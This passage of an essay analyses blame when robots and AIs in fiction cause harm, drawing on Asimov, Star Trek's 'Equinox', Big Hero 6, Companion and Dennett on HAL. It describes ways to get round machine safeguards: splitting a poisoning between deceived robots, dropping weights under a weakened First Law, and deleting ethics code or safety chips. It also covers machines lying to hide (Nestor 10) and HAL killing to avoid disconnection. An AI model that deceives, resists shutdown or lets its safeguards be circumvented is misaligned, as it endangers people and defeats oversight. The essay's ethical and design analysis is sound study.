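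Even if the doubles know everything, they are not necessarily to blame. Stendahl's robots have no Three Laws to stop them, but none of them ever hesitates, and nothing in the story suggests that they could refuse. Either way, their part in the deaths leaves no responsibility gap, because Stendahl planned the evening for years, befriended his victims in order to invite them, and gets roughly what he asked for. Pikes shares the blame, although he remarks that he is paid for his work.

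Robots bound by Asimov's Three Laws would have refused to strangle Miss Blunt if they knew she was human. But Stendahl could have told them that she was only a robot copy, as the guests believed. Some of the robots in *The Naked Sun* help to kill without knowing it.

### Whether the onlookers share the blame

The guests in "Usher II" laugh at the costumes and decorations before the killing starts, not while their friends die. The laughter after the strangling comes from Miss Blunt's double. Miss Pope, who saw the strangling, runs up white-faced and sobbing, and Garrett cries out. Miss Pope stops crying only when she sees Miss Blunt apparently alive, so it is hard to see what more she should have done.

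Garrett has less of an excuse. He investigates people for a living, and he knows how convincing a robot double can be because he has just used one to deceive Stendahl. He arrives saying that you can't depend on other people's robots. He recognises some of the deaths from books he has burned, and he knows how bitter Stendahl is about the burning. Yet he goes on drinking and waits for the demolition crew. Pulling the body out of the chimney and finding wires would only have spoiled a party trick, but because he didn't look, more people died. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, even a slight doubt is a reason to check, and Garrett had one, since he admits that the first killing unnerved him. Still, his fault is carelessness, which is much less serious than murder.

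Stendahl instead blames Garrett for his ignorance, telling him before laying the last brick that ignorance is fatal. Garrett burned Poe's books on other people's advice without properly reading them, so he did not recognise the cellar from "The Cask of Amontillado". People can be to blame for ignorance they chose, as Garrett chose his. But reading Poe would only have helped Garrett save himself, so his ignorance did not wrong Stendahl.

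Suppose a guest had laughed at the strangling, sure that the victim was a machine. Her state of mind would have been the same as if it really were one. If laughing is a fault, it is the same fault in both cases. Learning that the victim was human would horrify her, but she would be no guiltier unless she had reason to suspect it.

The onlookers in "Evidence" look rather bad in this comparison. They believed they had seen a man knocked senseless, and they elected Byerley, who had hit him. Byerley says that the emotional effect made his victory certain, as he intended. Some voters may just have been relieved to conclude that he was human. But the possibility that the heckler was a robot doesn't excuse them, because they thought he was a man.

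Calvin is more to blame than any voter. The public cannot tell a robot from a human and relies on her, and the newspapers print her remark to the reporter as her official verdict. A week before Byerley takes office, she visits him and explains how he could have faked the test. She has no proof, but she told the press without qualification that he was human, when she could have said that the test was flawed. Earlier she offers to resign rather than lie for her employer, yet she now tells Byerley that she hopes to vote for him for a higher office. Asimov does not say whether she had already seen the flaw when she spoke to the reporter.

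## "Little Lost Robot" and The Naked Sun: harm done by robots forbidden to harm

Unlike the robots that kill the guests in "Usher II", Asimov's robots are bound by the Three Laws, yet he found ways for them to endanger people's lives. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), another story in *I, Robot*, engineers have left out half of the First Law. In the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the Law is complete, but a poisoner gets around it by giving each robot a task that looks harmless.

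### Half of the First Law

"Little Lost Robot" takes place at Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids where physicists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. Their work sometimes exposes them to gamma rays. A man can stand in a moderate field for half an hour without harm, but the same rays destroy a robot's brain. Robots kept rushing in to drag the men out, and unless the field was very weak, the robots collapsed before reaching them. When the men explained that they were safe, the robots answered that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out did not stop them, because the First Law outranks the Second.

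The government therefore had the manufacturer build a few robots with a shorter First Law, which forbids harming a human being but does not mention inaction. These robots can watch a technician work in the rays without interfering. Everyone involved kept the change secret, because the government had defended robots to a hostile public by promising that the First Law was unbreakable. Even Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, hears of it only when one of the modified robots disappears.

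Gerald Black, a young physicist at Hyper Base who is behind with his work, loses his temper with a robot called Nestor 10, swears at it and tells it to go and lose itself. He means this figuratively, and nobody at the base gives a cruel order. Clarke says a robot must be able to distinguish an order from a casual request, which Nestor 10 apparently can't do. It hides among sixty-two new robots of the same model on a cargo ship. When Calvin questions all sixty-three, each denies having worked at the base.

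One of them is therefore lying, although Calvin has strictly ordered them to tell the truth. Her colleague Peter Bogert sees nothing sinister in this. He argues that Black gave his order with the greatest possible urgency and had the best right to command Nestor 10, so no later order can cancel it, and the robot naturally defends what it is doing. Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, builds on this explanation, arguing that a machine that defends its orders has to notice obstacles and find ways past them, which makes it a perfect slave but also makes it appear to think. On this reading, the robot lies in order to obey Black. Calvin believes that it also resents his insults and wants to prove itself superior to humans, and that half a First Law may not be enough to restrain it.

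### The falling weight

Bogert challenges her to name one way in which a modified robot could hurt anybody. Her answer goes step by step:

1. A robot holds a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away before it lands.
2. The robot lets go. Since it can still prevent any injury, letting go does not count as harming the man.
3. The weight falls. Gravity is now moving it, and the robot is no longer doing anything.
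4. The robot changes its mind and stands still. The weight hits the man, but the shortened Law has nothing against standing still.

A robot with the complete Law could also let go of the weight, but it would then have to catch it.

Calvin's example seems to require that the robot intends to catch the weight when it lets go. If it already wanted the man dead, letting go would be a way of killing him, and even the shortened Law ought to forbid that. So a robot could hardly plan to kill a man this way. It would have to start wanting him dead in the second or so while the weight was falling. Bogert calls the idea an awful stretch of imagination, and he has a point about what a robot would do on its own.

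The killing becomes much easier to arrange if a human gives the orders. Nobody in the story considers this, but it follows from the ranking of the Laws. If a man tells a modified robot to drop the weight over a colleague as a cruel joke and catch it at the last moment, the robot can obey, provided it doesn't count fright as harm. While the weight is falling, the man orders the robot to stand still. The shortened First Law does not require a rescue, so the Second Law requires the robot to obey. The robot need not resent anyone or change its mind for the colleague to be killed.

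Human law does not leave this gap. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, though accidentally, and so had a duty to do something about it. Someone who dropped a weight and then decided not to catch it would be in a far worse legal position.

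A similar duty would have suited Hyper Base better than the rule the engineers chose. They could have excused robots from rescuing people in general but required them to prevent injury from any danger the robots themselves had started. The men could then have worked in the gamma rays, and a robot that dropped a weight would have had to catch it regardless of orders. The rule would need some care, because Nestor 10 helped Black with the field generators, and a robot that had switched one on might treat the rays as a danger it had started.

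### Robots with the complete Law that sit still

Calvin tries to find Nestor 10 by experiment. A man sits in a chair while a weight drops towards him, and a beam of force knocks it aside at the last moment. The sixty-two normal robots have to spring forward every time, even after they have seen that he is safe. Nestor 10 does not have to, but it springs forward with them ten times in a row.

Next Calvin has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the man, and tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them. She expects the normal robots to try to save him anyway and Nestor 10 to stay in its seat. None of the sixty-three moves. When she interviews them afterwards, she learns that one of them had suggested the evening before that a robot that died on the way could not save the man, and would not be there to save anyone else later. None of them can remember which robot it was,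 but she concludes it was Nestor 10.

These sixty-two robots had the complete First Law, and nobody had altered their brains or ordered them to sit still. They watched a weight fall towards a man because they had come to believe that they could not save him, and the Law does not require a robot to attempt an impossible rescue.

Calvin then uses the same weakness to set a trap. She sits in the chair herself, and Bogert warns each robot that deadly gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger. The rays are actually harmless infrared. The normal robots can detect radiation but cannot identify its type, so they stay where they are. Nestor 10, who has learned some physics from the technicians, recognises the infrared, expects the others to rush forward, and gets up. If the beam of force had failed, sixty-two law-abiding robots would have let Calvin die because they believed a lie she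 had arranged.

After Calvin identifies Nestor 10, it comes towards her, insisting that no one must find it, and forces her to the ground. Black floods the room with real gamma rays, destroying the robot. Calvin later says that it did not exactly attack her but was trying to, and that what was left of the First Law was holding it back.

This scene is exciting but reveals less about the rule than the falling weight does, because the falling weight exploits a gap in the rule's wording. The missing clause cannot explain the attack, since even the shortened Law forbids injuring someone and outranks Black's order. Asimov has to rely on Calvin's theory that every robot resents taking orders from its inferiors and that only the First Law keeps it obedient. Blum takes that theory seriously and compares the Three Laws to the laws that kept slaves subordinate. But the theory concerns imaginary brains,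 and Bogert's calculations for the same brains show only a very small chance of breakdown.

### Poison in two steps

*The Naked Sun* takes place on Solaria, a planet with about twenty thousand people and some two hundred million robots. Solarians can hardly bear to be in the same room, so they meet by projected image and have robots do everything else. Elijah Baley, the detective from "Mirror Image", comes from Earth to investigate the murder of a scientist, Rikaine Delmarre. He is speaking by image to Hannis Gruer, the planet's head of security, when Gruer takes a drink and collapses. Gruer has been poisoned but survives, and only robots had handled his drink.

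Solarians think robots cannot take part in such a crime. Baley explains to Jothan Leebig, the planet's leading roboticist, how they could. Suppose a man orders a robot to add a liquid to a glass of milk. He tells it that the liquid is harmless, that he only wants to see what it does to milk, and that he will have the mixture thrown away. He also orders it to forget the whole thing. Another robot, which knows nothing about the liquid, then serves the milk.

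Baley explains why the poisoner needs two robots. If a man told one robot to put an unknown liquid into milk and give it to somebody, the First Law would make the robot ask what the liquid was, and it might refuse even if he said the liquid was safe. The poisoner instead promises the mixing robot that he will throw the milk away, so it has no reason to think anyone will drink it. The serving robot expects someone to drink the milk but has no reason to think it is unsafe. Because the mixing robot has to forget what it did, nobody can learn the truth by questioning it.

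Someone uses much the same method against Baley. A robot gives a boy a poison-tipped arrow, and the boy, who does not know about the poison, shoots at Baley and misses.

Baley argues that people misquote the First Law. He says it properly forbids a robot to do anything it knows will harm a human being, or to knowingly let one come to harm by doing nothing. Both robots that handle the milk obey that Law.

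Clarke claims that nobody can use a robot as a tool or accomplice in murder. That may be true of accomplices, since an accomplice has to know what he is helping with, but it isn't true of tools, which are all the poisoner needs.

Better engineering could not remove the defect Baley has discovered, because a robot can act only on what it believes. Any rule built into its brain therefore depends on its beliefs, whether or not the rule mentions them. Engineers can decide how much suspicion should be enough to stop it. The normal robots at Hyper Base acted on the mere chance that a man might lose track of time. A robot that nervous would have asked why anyone wanted a strange liquid in a glass of milk. But the robots at Hyper Base could see a man standing in the rays. The mixing robot sees only a glass, and the poisoner succeeds by keeping it from thinking of the victim.

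### Warships that expect no crew

Baley eventually accuses Leebig of organising the poisoning and Delmarre's murder, and gives his military research as the motive. Leebig wants to build warships with robot brains and no crew. A normal robot would refuse to fire on a ship with people aboard. But a ship that had never carried anybody would assume that other ships were empty too, and its makers could block any enemy message that might correct the mistake. Without air, water or living quarters, it would also have room for more armour and weapons.

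Leebig does not need to divide the work among these ships as he divided the poisoning. Each ship would know that it was destroying other ships and exactly how to do it. Its only error would be to believe that those ships had no humans aboard, and its maker would have arranged for it to keep believing this.

An engineer who blocks messages that could correct the mistaken belief that a ship has no crew evidently knows that there are people aboard. In Asimov's plot, Leebig then makes the opposite mistake. He takes the robot Daneel, who looks human, for a man, panics at the thought of meeting him in person, and kills himself.

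### Innocent agents

Leebig protests to Baley that the murderer in the milk example would be the man who gave the orders. Courts have long taken the same view of crimes carried out by an innocent agent, whether a deceived adult or someone too young or too mentally ill to be responsible. They treat the crime as the work of the person who arranged it. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, a set of model provisions that many American states have drawn on, applies this rule to anyone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the act. The person who causes the act must have the state of mind that the crime requires, which for murder is usually an intention to kill.

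An English case from 1840, *R v Michael*, closely resembles Baley's example. Catherine Michael, who wanted her baby dead, gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder. She had deceived the nurse and never asked the boy to do anything, but the baby died of her poison as she had intended.

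The poisoning of Gruer is simpler, because both robots did just what Leebig wanted. He intended Gruer to die, lied to the mixing robot, and relied on the serving robot's ignorance. Neither robot did everything the crime required, but Section 2.06 allows a court to combine a defendant's own conduct with the conduct of others for which he is accountable. Since Gruer survived, the crime is attempted murder.

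Delmarre's murder fits the doctrine less well. At the end of the novel, Baley reveals that the victim's wife, Gladia, struck the blow in a blind rage during a quarrel. Leebig had arranged for a robot with detachable limbs to hand her one of its arms. The robot may have been an innocent agent, but nobody deceived Gladia about what a heavy metal arm would do. Whether she counts as an irresponsible person depends on how much control she had lost in her rage. Courts are usually reluctant to acquit a killer on those grounds, although they may convict her of a lesser crime. Leebig could be guilty along with her, but neither of them could claim that she had merely been his instrument.

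### Hallevy's model and the tool objection

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli legal scholar, proposed in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that courts apply the same doctrine, which he calls perpetration via another, to AI. The machine takes the place of the child or the deceived nurse and is not guilty of anything. The guilty person is either the programmer who designed it to commit the crime or the user who told it to. His examples include a programmer whose factory robot burns down the factory at night and an owner who orders a household robot to attack intruders.

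Hallevy limits this model to cases in which somebody uses the machine to commit a crime he intends. When a machine commits an offence nobody intended, he proposes another model, under which the programmer or user is liable if he should have foreseen the offence as a natural and probable consequence. His most controversial proposal is to hold the machine itself criminally liable if it meets the mental requirements of an offence. Leebig's orders are clearly perpetration via another, but Black's outburst is not, because he did not want to hurt anybody. If Nestor 10 had killed Calvin, a prosecutor would have had to show that Black should have foreseen it, or else pursue the officials who ordered robots with only half of the First Law.

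One can object that the doctrine adds nothing, since a machine is simply a tool. A man who shoots his neighbour is guilty by his own act, and no court needs to decide whether the gun was innocent. Hallevy comes close to this view when he compares an AI used in this way to a burglar's screwdriver and to a dog whose master sets it on someone. The Model Penal Code also speaks of an innocent or irresponsible *person*, which a robot is not. The law normally treats what an informed adult freely does as that adult's own responsibility, so it needs a special rule to explain why a deceived nurse is different, but it needs no such rule for a screwdriver.

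The objection is right about Leebig's guilt. He is guilty whether a court calls the robots agents or tools, and calling them tools is simpler and avoids suggesting that a machine might one day be guilty enough to put on trial. A court also needs no special doctrine when a machine does something slightly different from what its user planned. It can ask whether the user caused the harm and intended it, as it would if he had fired a gun and the bullet had glanced off a wall.

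However, "tool" doesn't fully describe the robot's role in Gruer's house, because a tool doesn't have to be deceived. Leebig had to make up a story about an experiment with milk, because a robot that knew the truth would have refused. In that respect the mixing robot is more like the nurse than the bottle of laudanum. Robots of this sort also fit the Code's word "innocent" better than "irresponsible", since they understand that poisoning is forbidden but don't know that they are doing it. In most of Hallevy's cases the machine understands nothing, so the comparison with a tool is more convincing.

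### Protecting the person who drinks the milk

A court could later blame the right man and find the robots blameless, but that would not have protected Gruer from the poison in his glass. A robot's innocence is a reason not to punish it, but does not make it any safer. A designer therefore cannot stop at checking that a machine will never knowingly do wrong, because both of Leebig's robots would pass that test.

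Having each robot check its orders more carefully would not be enough either, because mixing a liquid into milk and serving milk are ordinary household tasks, and only the combination is dangerous. A robot could refuse every order whose purpose it did not fully understand, but then it would be nearly useless, like the ones that kept rushing into the gamma rays. Clarke points out that the Laws generally do not prevent a robot from asking for clarification, which would help against a careless human but not against a poisoner, who would lie again.

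It would be better to have the robots share information. Solaria's robots can communicate by radio, so the serving robot could ask whether another robot had done anything to the milk. Leebig seems to have foreseen this, since in the milk example the man orders the mixing robot to forget. An engineer could therefore start by making that order impossible to obey. If robots had to record what they put into food, and a serving robot had to read that record, it would learn about the added liquid before anyone drank the milk. A poisoner could still add the liquid himself, but he would have to enter the house, which takes unusual courage on Solaria.

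Shared records would not keep the warships from attacking people. The warships would need to be told that the other ships had people aboard, and Leebig planned to control which messages they received.

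## "Equinox", Big Hero 6 and Companion: changing the machine before giving the order

Leebig lied to the robots in *The Naked Sun* because they would have refused to poison anyone knowingly. Someone who can alter the machine doesn't need to lie. In "Equinox" (1999), a two-part *Star Trek: Voyager* episode, the Disney film *Big Hero 6* (2014) and the thriller *Companion* (2025), a human removes whatever would have made a machine refuse. The machine then attacks somebody knowing what it is doing, so it lacks the excuse of ignorance that the robots handling the milk had.

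### The Doctor in "Equinox"

Two starships, *Voyager* and *Equinox*, are stranded on the far side of the Galaxy. Rudy Ransom, captain of the *Equinox*, has been killing alien creatures and using their bodies as fuel to get home faster. He has two members of *Voyager*'s crew aboard. Seven of Nine has locked his engine with codes she won't reveal, and the Doctor is a hologram who normally runs *Voyager*'s sickbay.

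According to the *Equinox, Part II* entry in Memory Alpha, a Star Trek fan encyclopedia, one of Ransom's officers, Burke, suggests extracting the codes from Seven against her will. The Doctor protests. Ransom deletes the Doctor's ethical subroutines, the part of his program that made him object, and has him get the codes by any means necessary. The Doctor reports that he will have to remove an implant that indexes Seven's memories, which will severely damage her higher brain functions. Ransom begs her to give in and says she leaves him no choice. She answers that he destroys living things to get what he wants, then claims they left him no choice. Ransom lets the Doctor go ahead.

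When Ransom looks in later, the Doctor is about an hour from finishing and has Seven singing along with him. He says she was keeping Ransom from getting his crew home, so she gave him no choice. Ransom is shaken to hear his own excuse from a machine whose conscience he has deleted. Soon afterwards he decides to surrender, and Burke mutinies.

The Doctor gets his ethical subroutines back and returns to *Voyager*. He tells Seven it is "quite disconcerting" that someone only has to flick a switch to turn him into Mr. Hyde, and she promises to help him install safeguards. Nobody treats him as a culprit. Burke and Ransom die, and *Voyager*'s captain, Kathryn Janeway, strips the five surviving members of Ransom's crew of their rank.

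The *Equinox* has its own medical hologram, also without ethical subroutines, which spends most of the episode aboard *Voyager* posing as the Doctor and sending Burke the secrets of the ship's shields. When the real Doctor returns, he deletes it. He has reason to hurry, since it is threatening to blow up the equipment that projects him. But no one tries to restore the other hologram, and if the loss of his ethics excuses the Doctor, it ought to excuse that hologram too.

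Janeway also behaves cruelly, though nobody has altered her. To make a captured *Equinox* crewman talk, she ties him up and lowers the shields that protect him from the vengeful aliens. Her first officer, Chakotay, pulls him out just in time. Memory Alpha quotes Ronald D. Moore, who worked on the script, as saying he wanted to show how pressure could turn a by-the-book captain into someone like Ransom. He was furious that the ending let her off with a shrug and a smile. He had a point, because Janeway acted out of her own anger and so has less excuse than the Doctor, whom Ransom made cruel over his objections.

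### Baymax in Big Hero 6

Baymax is an inflatable healthcare robot. His inventor, Tadashi Hamada, dies after running into a burning building to save his professor, Robert Callaghan. Tadashi's fourteen-year-old brother, Hiro, equips Baymax for fighting and hunts the masked man he thinks caused the fire. The man turns out to be Callaghan, who faked his death and doesn't care that Tadashi died.

In *Big Hero 6*, Baymax's programming prevents him from harming humans. Hiro removes the chip containing Baymax's healthcare program and orders him to kill Callaghan, although Hiro's friends object. Baymax obeys, but Honey Lemon, one of the friends, puts the chip back before he can kill Callaghan, who escapes. When Hiro later tries to remove the chip again, Baymax shows him recordings of Tadashi's work on the robot, as a reminder that Tadashi built Baymax to help people. Hiro apologises to Baymax and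 to his friends.

Big Hero 6 portrays Hiro as at fault but sympathetic, a grieving child who stopped in time. Callaghan shows where Hiro was heading. He also wants revenge, on the businessman whose experiment seems to have killed his daughter, and he ends the film under arrest.

*Tadashi Hamada's Legacy*, an essay on the website Diabolical Plots, is more critical of Hiro. It compares removing the chip to lobotomising a friend who disagrees with you, and criticises Hiro for exploiting Baymax's trust by passing off a quest for revenge as grief counselling. If that is right, Hiro begins with something like Leebig's method, giving a harmless reason for a dangerous project. This gets Baymax to join the hunt, but it cannot get him to kill.

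Removing the chip also makes Hiro's intention unmistakable. Someone who tells an ordinary robot to kill can claim he was only venting and expected it to refuse. Hiro can't claim that, because he knew Baymax would refuse and made sure the robot couldn't. Ransom did the same to the Doctor after hearing him protest.

### Iris in Companion

Iris thinks she is Josh's girlfriend, but she is a robot he rents from a company called Empathix, and an app on his phone controls her emotions and intelligence. Factory programming prevents companion robots from harming humans, according to The Wellesley News' *A spoiler-filled "Companion" review*, but Josh has removed that restriction. He takes Iris to a lake house belonging to Sergey, the boyfriend of his friend Kat. Sergey tries to sexually assault Iris, and she kills him with a knife that, according to Ng's (2025) Film Threat review, *Companion*, she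 finds in her pocket. Josh and Kat wanted Sergey dead so they could steal $12 million from his safe.

Josh makes Iris able to kill but never orders her to, and his plan works because she has a good reason of her own to do it. When she comes back to the house covered in blood and tries to explain what happened, he shuts her down by telling her to go to sleep.

If Iris were human, most people would call the killing self-defence. The Wellesley News reviewer says Josh perverted what a companion was meant to be by giving her the ability to kill. Josh did pervert what Empathix intended, but a companion with its factory settings could not have fought Sergey off. He removed the restriction for a wicked purpose, but this also gave Iris a power of self-defence that humans take for granted.

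Iris then escapes with Josh's phone and raises her own intelligence setting from 40 to 100 per cent. Josh reprograms another companion, Patrick, to be loyal to him. He also removes Patrick's restriction on harming people, turns up his aggression and sends him after Iris. Patrick kills a police officer on the way. When Kat tries to leave with her share of the money, Josh tells Patrick to "stop her", and Patrick kills her.

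Josh then calls Empathix to collect Iris, claiming she is malfunctioning. He learns that companions record everything they experience, so he orders Patrick to kill the two employees who came for her. Patrick kills one. Iris stops him by reviving his memories of Eli, the boyfriend he loved before Josh reprogrammed him, and Patrick destroys himself in grief. The other employee, Teddy, frees Iris from the app. She goes back to the house and kills Josh.

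The film's writer and director, Drew Hancock, told Inverse that while working on the story he realised he related more to the robot than to the human characters. He changed Josh from the script's hero to its antagonist. Film Colossus interprets the film as blaming people who ignore safety guidelines rather than the technology. That describes Josh's treatment of Patrick well, but it makes the murder of Sergey sound too much like careless use of a product.

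### Whether the altered machine is the same agent

Suppose a man slips a surgeon a drug that leaves her skill and memory intact but removes all concern for her patients. He then asks her to cut into a prisoner's brain to find a password, and she cheerfully begins. Most people would blame the man far more than the surgeon, even though she knew what she was doing.

The surgeon may have done it but have an excuse, because someone else caused the state of mind she acted from. Or the drug may have changed her so much that the person holding the scalpel was not really her. In the first case, it would still make sense for her to apologise to the prisoner, as people do when they have hurt someone by accident. In the second, she would have no more to apologise for than a stranger would.

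The Doctor evidently thinks he was the one who did it. He remembers what happened and worries that someone could turn him into Mr. Hyde. But the comparison is unfair, because in Robert Louis Stevenson's story Dr. Jekyll mixes the potion and drinks it himself.

Deleting the Doctor's ethics would explain why he no longer minds hurting Seven, but not why he wants to get the codes for Ransom, who is holding him prisoner. Either Ransom changed more than the ethical subroutines, or the Doctor was already disposed to obey whoever was in command, and his ethics had kept that in check. In the second case, he seems more like Baymax without his chip than like Mr. Hyde.

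It is easier to say of Baymax than of the surgeon that someone else did it. The surgeon presumably still has a conscience, which the drug suppresses until it wears off. Baymax's concern for people seems to be entirely on the chip, and nothing in him resists Hiro's order once the chip is out. The end of the film supports this view. Baymax's body is lost, but Hiro finds the chip and builds a new body around it, and everyone treats the result as Baymax. If Baymax is wherever the chip is, he was not present when his body attacked Callaghan.

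Josh changes Iris much less, removing one prohibition and leaving her fears and attachments alone. She fights Sergey because she is terrified of him, and she would have been just as terrified with the prohibition in place. The change is like curing her of a paralysis. Patrick is more like the drugged surgeon, because Josh gives him a new loyalty and his love for Eli survives underneath it.

An alteration therefore seems to excuse a machine when it supplies the motive or removes the concern that would have restrained the machine. It excuses much less when it only lets the machine do something it already had reason to do. Iris's alteration therefore does little to excuse her killing of Sergey, but she has another defence.

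One could instead treat the human and the machine as a single agent. F. Allan Hanson's 2009 paper on "extended agencies" (abstract on PhilArchive) discusses theorists who attribute some actions to such composite agents. The operation on Seven fits this description, since Ransom supplied the purpose and the Doctor the skill. But the idea doesn't help much in assigning blame, because Ransom had just disabled the Doctor's objections.

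### Dennett's argument that a machine could be to blame

The discussion so far has considered whether the machines have an excuse, but a machine needs an excuse only if it could be to blame. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a computer could be. The MIT Press republished the essay online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) that runs a spaceship and kills four of its crew.

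Dennett begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Legally, guilt depends on whether the killer had a certain purpose or belief, or was negligent, not on what he felt, so a murderer who kills coldly is no less guilty. Dennett says many computer programs already have purposes and beliefs, at least of a skeletal kind. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, it deserved the credit because it, rather than its designers, had found the winning moves.

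Deep Blue still could not be guilty of anything, because it could only play chess and had no option to cheat. Dennett thinks moral responsibility also requires "higher-order intentionality", meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. HAL shows signs of this when he says he can't rid himself of a suspicion about the mission. A responsible machine would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing to people, though Dennett sets this requirement low, because many responsible adults are bad at imagining other people's lives.

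The appeal to cold-blooded murderers is weaker than it looks. Such a killer's legal guilt does not depend on whether he felt anything at the time, but he is a human being who has presumably felt pain and fear at some point. Véliz could accept everything Dennett says about such killers and still deny that a machine with no feelings could be guilty.

Dennett then considers three excuses that HAL might offer:

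- **Insanity.** HAL has something like emotions, and the stress of the mission may have unbalanced them.
- **Brainwashing.** Training makes a student more responsible and indoctrination makes a victim less so. Dennett draws the line at whether the agent can still think for itself, so that new evidence and good reasons can change its mind.
- **Duress.** The astronauts were planning to disconnect HAL, and he may not have known that they could reverse it, so he may have killed in self-defence.

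The last excuse does not apply to three of HAL's four victims, who were in hibernation and threatening nobody. Dennett adds that HAL may have believed the mission would fail without him. That is a different and more dangerous defence, because Ransom could say much the same about getting his crew home.

The test for brainwashing fits the Doctor well. After the deletion he can still reason, and he explains his actions to Ransom, but he no longer sees the damage to Seven as a reason to stop. His fear of becoming Mr. Hyde also shows the higher-order intentionality that Dennett asks for, because it is a wish about what he will want in future. He could therefore be blamed for other things he does, but the deletion excuses him for harming Seven. Baymax without his chip shows no sign of thinking about his own motives, so he probably can't be blamed in the first place.

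Iris meets Dennett's conditions most clearly. She adjusts her own intelligence, which gives her direct control over her own mind. When she returns to the house at the end, Josh can no longer control her and nobody has told her to kill him. He has tried to destroy her, and she kills him after a struggle, but she could apparently have driven away. Hancock invites the audience to cheer. Anyone who thinks of Iris as a person should at least ask whether she killed him for revenge.

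Holding Iris responsible for Josh's death would not make Josh less guilty of Sergey's. Dennett notes that people may congratulate Deep Blue's designers, or Kasparov's teachers, without denying that the player won the game. Blame works similarly, since two people who plan a murder together do not split the guilt. If a machine deserved some blame, the human who altered it would not deserve any less.

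### Whether these stories contain a responsibility gap

If machines are not to blame, there may be no one to hold responsible for some of the harm they do. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) traces this gap to machines that learn, such as those built on neural networks, because their makers and operators cannot predict their behaviour even in principle. Matthias argues that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

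Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that chooses its own targets does something that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it. It seems unfair to blame the programmers and the commanding officer if they could neither predict nor control the choice. Sparrow thinks blaming the weapon makes no sense either, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

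One reply is that a person can be at fault for using something unpredictable. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but he knows it may bite someone, so we can blame him for leaving the cage open. This reply is most convincing when the danger was obvious, and less so when the machine had behaved well for years or everyone took sensible precautions.

Another reply is that blame is only one part of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame for a machine's action, somebody may still have a duty to explain it to the victims, answer to the public, or stop it from happening again. Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, so it doesn't remove these other duties, though they can also go unmet if no one knows who has them.

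There is no responsibility gap in "Equinox" or *Big Hero 6*. Matthias writes about machines that change themselves by learning, in ways nobody chose. Ransom and Hiro each change a machine on purpose, at a definite moment, and it then does what they want. Ransom even hears in advance what the operation will do to Seven.

Sergey's death is hardly more difficult. It depended on a decision by Iris that Josh did not dictate, but he intended the result and altered her to bring it about. The deaths of Kat and the police officer come closer to a gap, because Josh did not clearly ask for either. He told Patrick to stop Kat and to bring Iris back. But he had just made Patrick more aggressive and able to kill, so the reply about the tiger applies to him, and he was at least reckless.

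The best candidate for a responsibility gap is Josh's own death. Nobody ordered it, and the only human who helped was Teddy, who freed Iris after she had saved his life. He is unlikely to have meant for her to kill a customer, though he might have guessed that she would be angry. If Iris is a moral agent, she is responsible and there is no gap. If she is only a machine, Josh is mostly to blame for his own death, and it isn't obvious who should bear any remaining blame.

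Josh tries to fake a responsibility gap for Sergey's death. He wants Empathix and the police to think that Iris malfunctioned and nobody intended the death. This can only work if investigators are ready to believe that robots sometimes just go wrong. The recordings inside Iris would expose him, so he tries to have the Empathix employees killed.

### What the makers owed

Empathix may also be at fault for making it so easy for Josh, even though he is guilty. A bank's customers can complain about a weak lock even though the burglar is to blame for the theft. The company rented out a machine strong enough to kill, with a restriction that a customer could remove. Whether it had a duty to prevent this would depend on whether it could foresee such tampering, how bad the results might be, and how much prevention would cost.

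According to The Wellesley News, an Empathix employee says people frequently use companions for target practice. Shooting at a robot is different from turning it into a weapon, but a company that knows customers shoot its robots should at least have considered that they might also use them as weapons. Empathix's recordings help establish who did what after somebody has died, but a warning to the company as soon as a customer removed the restriction might have saved Sergey.

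Tadashi has a better excuse, because he built a soft, inflatable nurse and could not have expected his brother to turn it into a fighting machine. Even so, he left Baymax able to move and take orders without the chip that made him safe. If removing the chip had switched Baymax off, Hiro could not have used him to try to kill Callaghan. Many ordinary machines have this kind of safeguard. A lawnmower with a safety handle stops when the user lets go, so the shutoff does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

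The Doctor is harder to protect, because someone has to be able to repair a ship's doctor, and Ransom, as a captain, has that access. The designers of the medical holograms let a captain delete a hologram's ethical subroutines and keep its surgical skill. The flaw isn't limited to the Doctor, since the *Equinox*'s own hologram has lost its ethics too. A program that could not perform surgery without its ethical subroutines would have been useless to Ransom.

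Locking those subroutines permanently would be a mistake, however, because the designers might have got the ethics wrong and someone would then need to correct the subroutines. The Doctor also got his conscience back only because his program could be changed a second time. A rule that two officers on different ships must approve any change would have stopped Ransom, but it would also have left a stranded ship unable to repair a faulty doctor.

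## Ancillary Justice and The Murderbot Diaries: a thinking machine that obeys

Ransom, Hiro and Josh got what they wanted by removing whatever would have made a machine refuse. The machines in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) and Martha Wells's series *The Murderbot Diaries* (from 2017) keep their scruples. They can understand and hate a cruel order and still carry it out.

### The shooting of Lieutenant Awn

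Breq, the narrator of *Ancillary Justice*, used to be a warship called *Justice of Toren*. Its mind ran the ship and many human bodies, called ancillaries, which served as its soldiers. The ship served an empire called the Radch. According to a review in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, the Radch takes prisoners on conquered planets, wipes their minds and puts the ship's mind in their place. The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, also has many bodies, which have split into factions secretly at war with each other.

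A study guide, SuperSummary's *Ancillary Justice*, gives the sequence of events:

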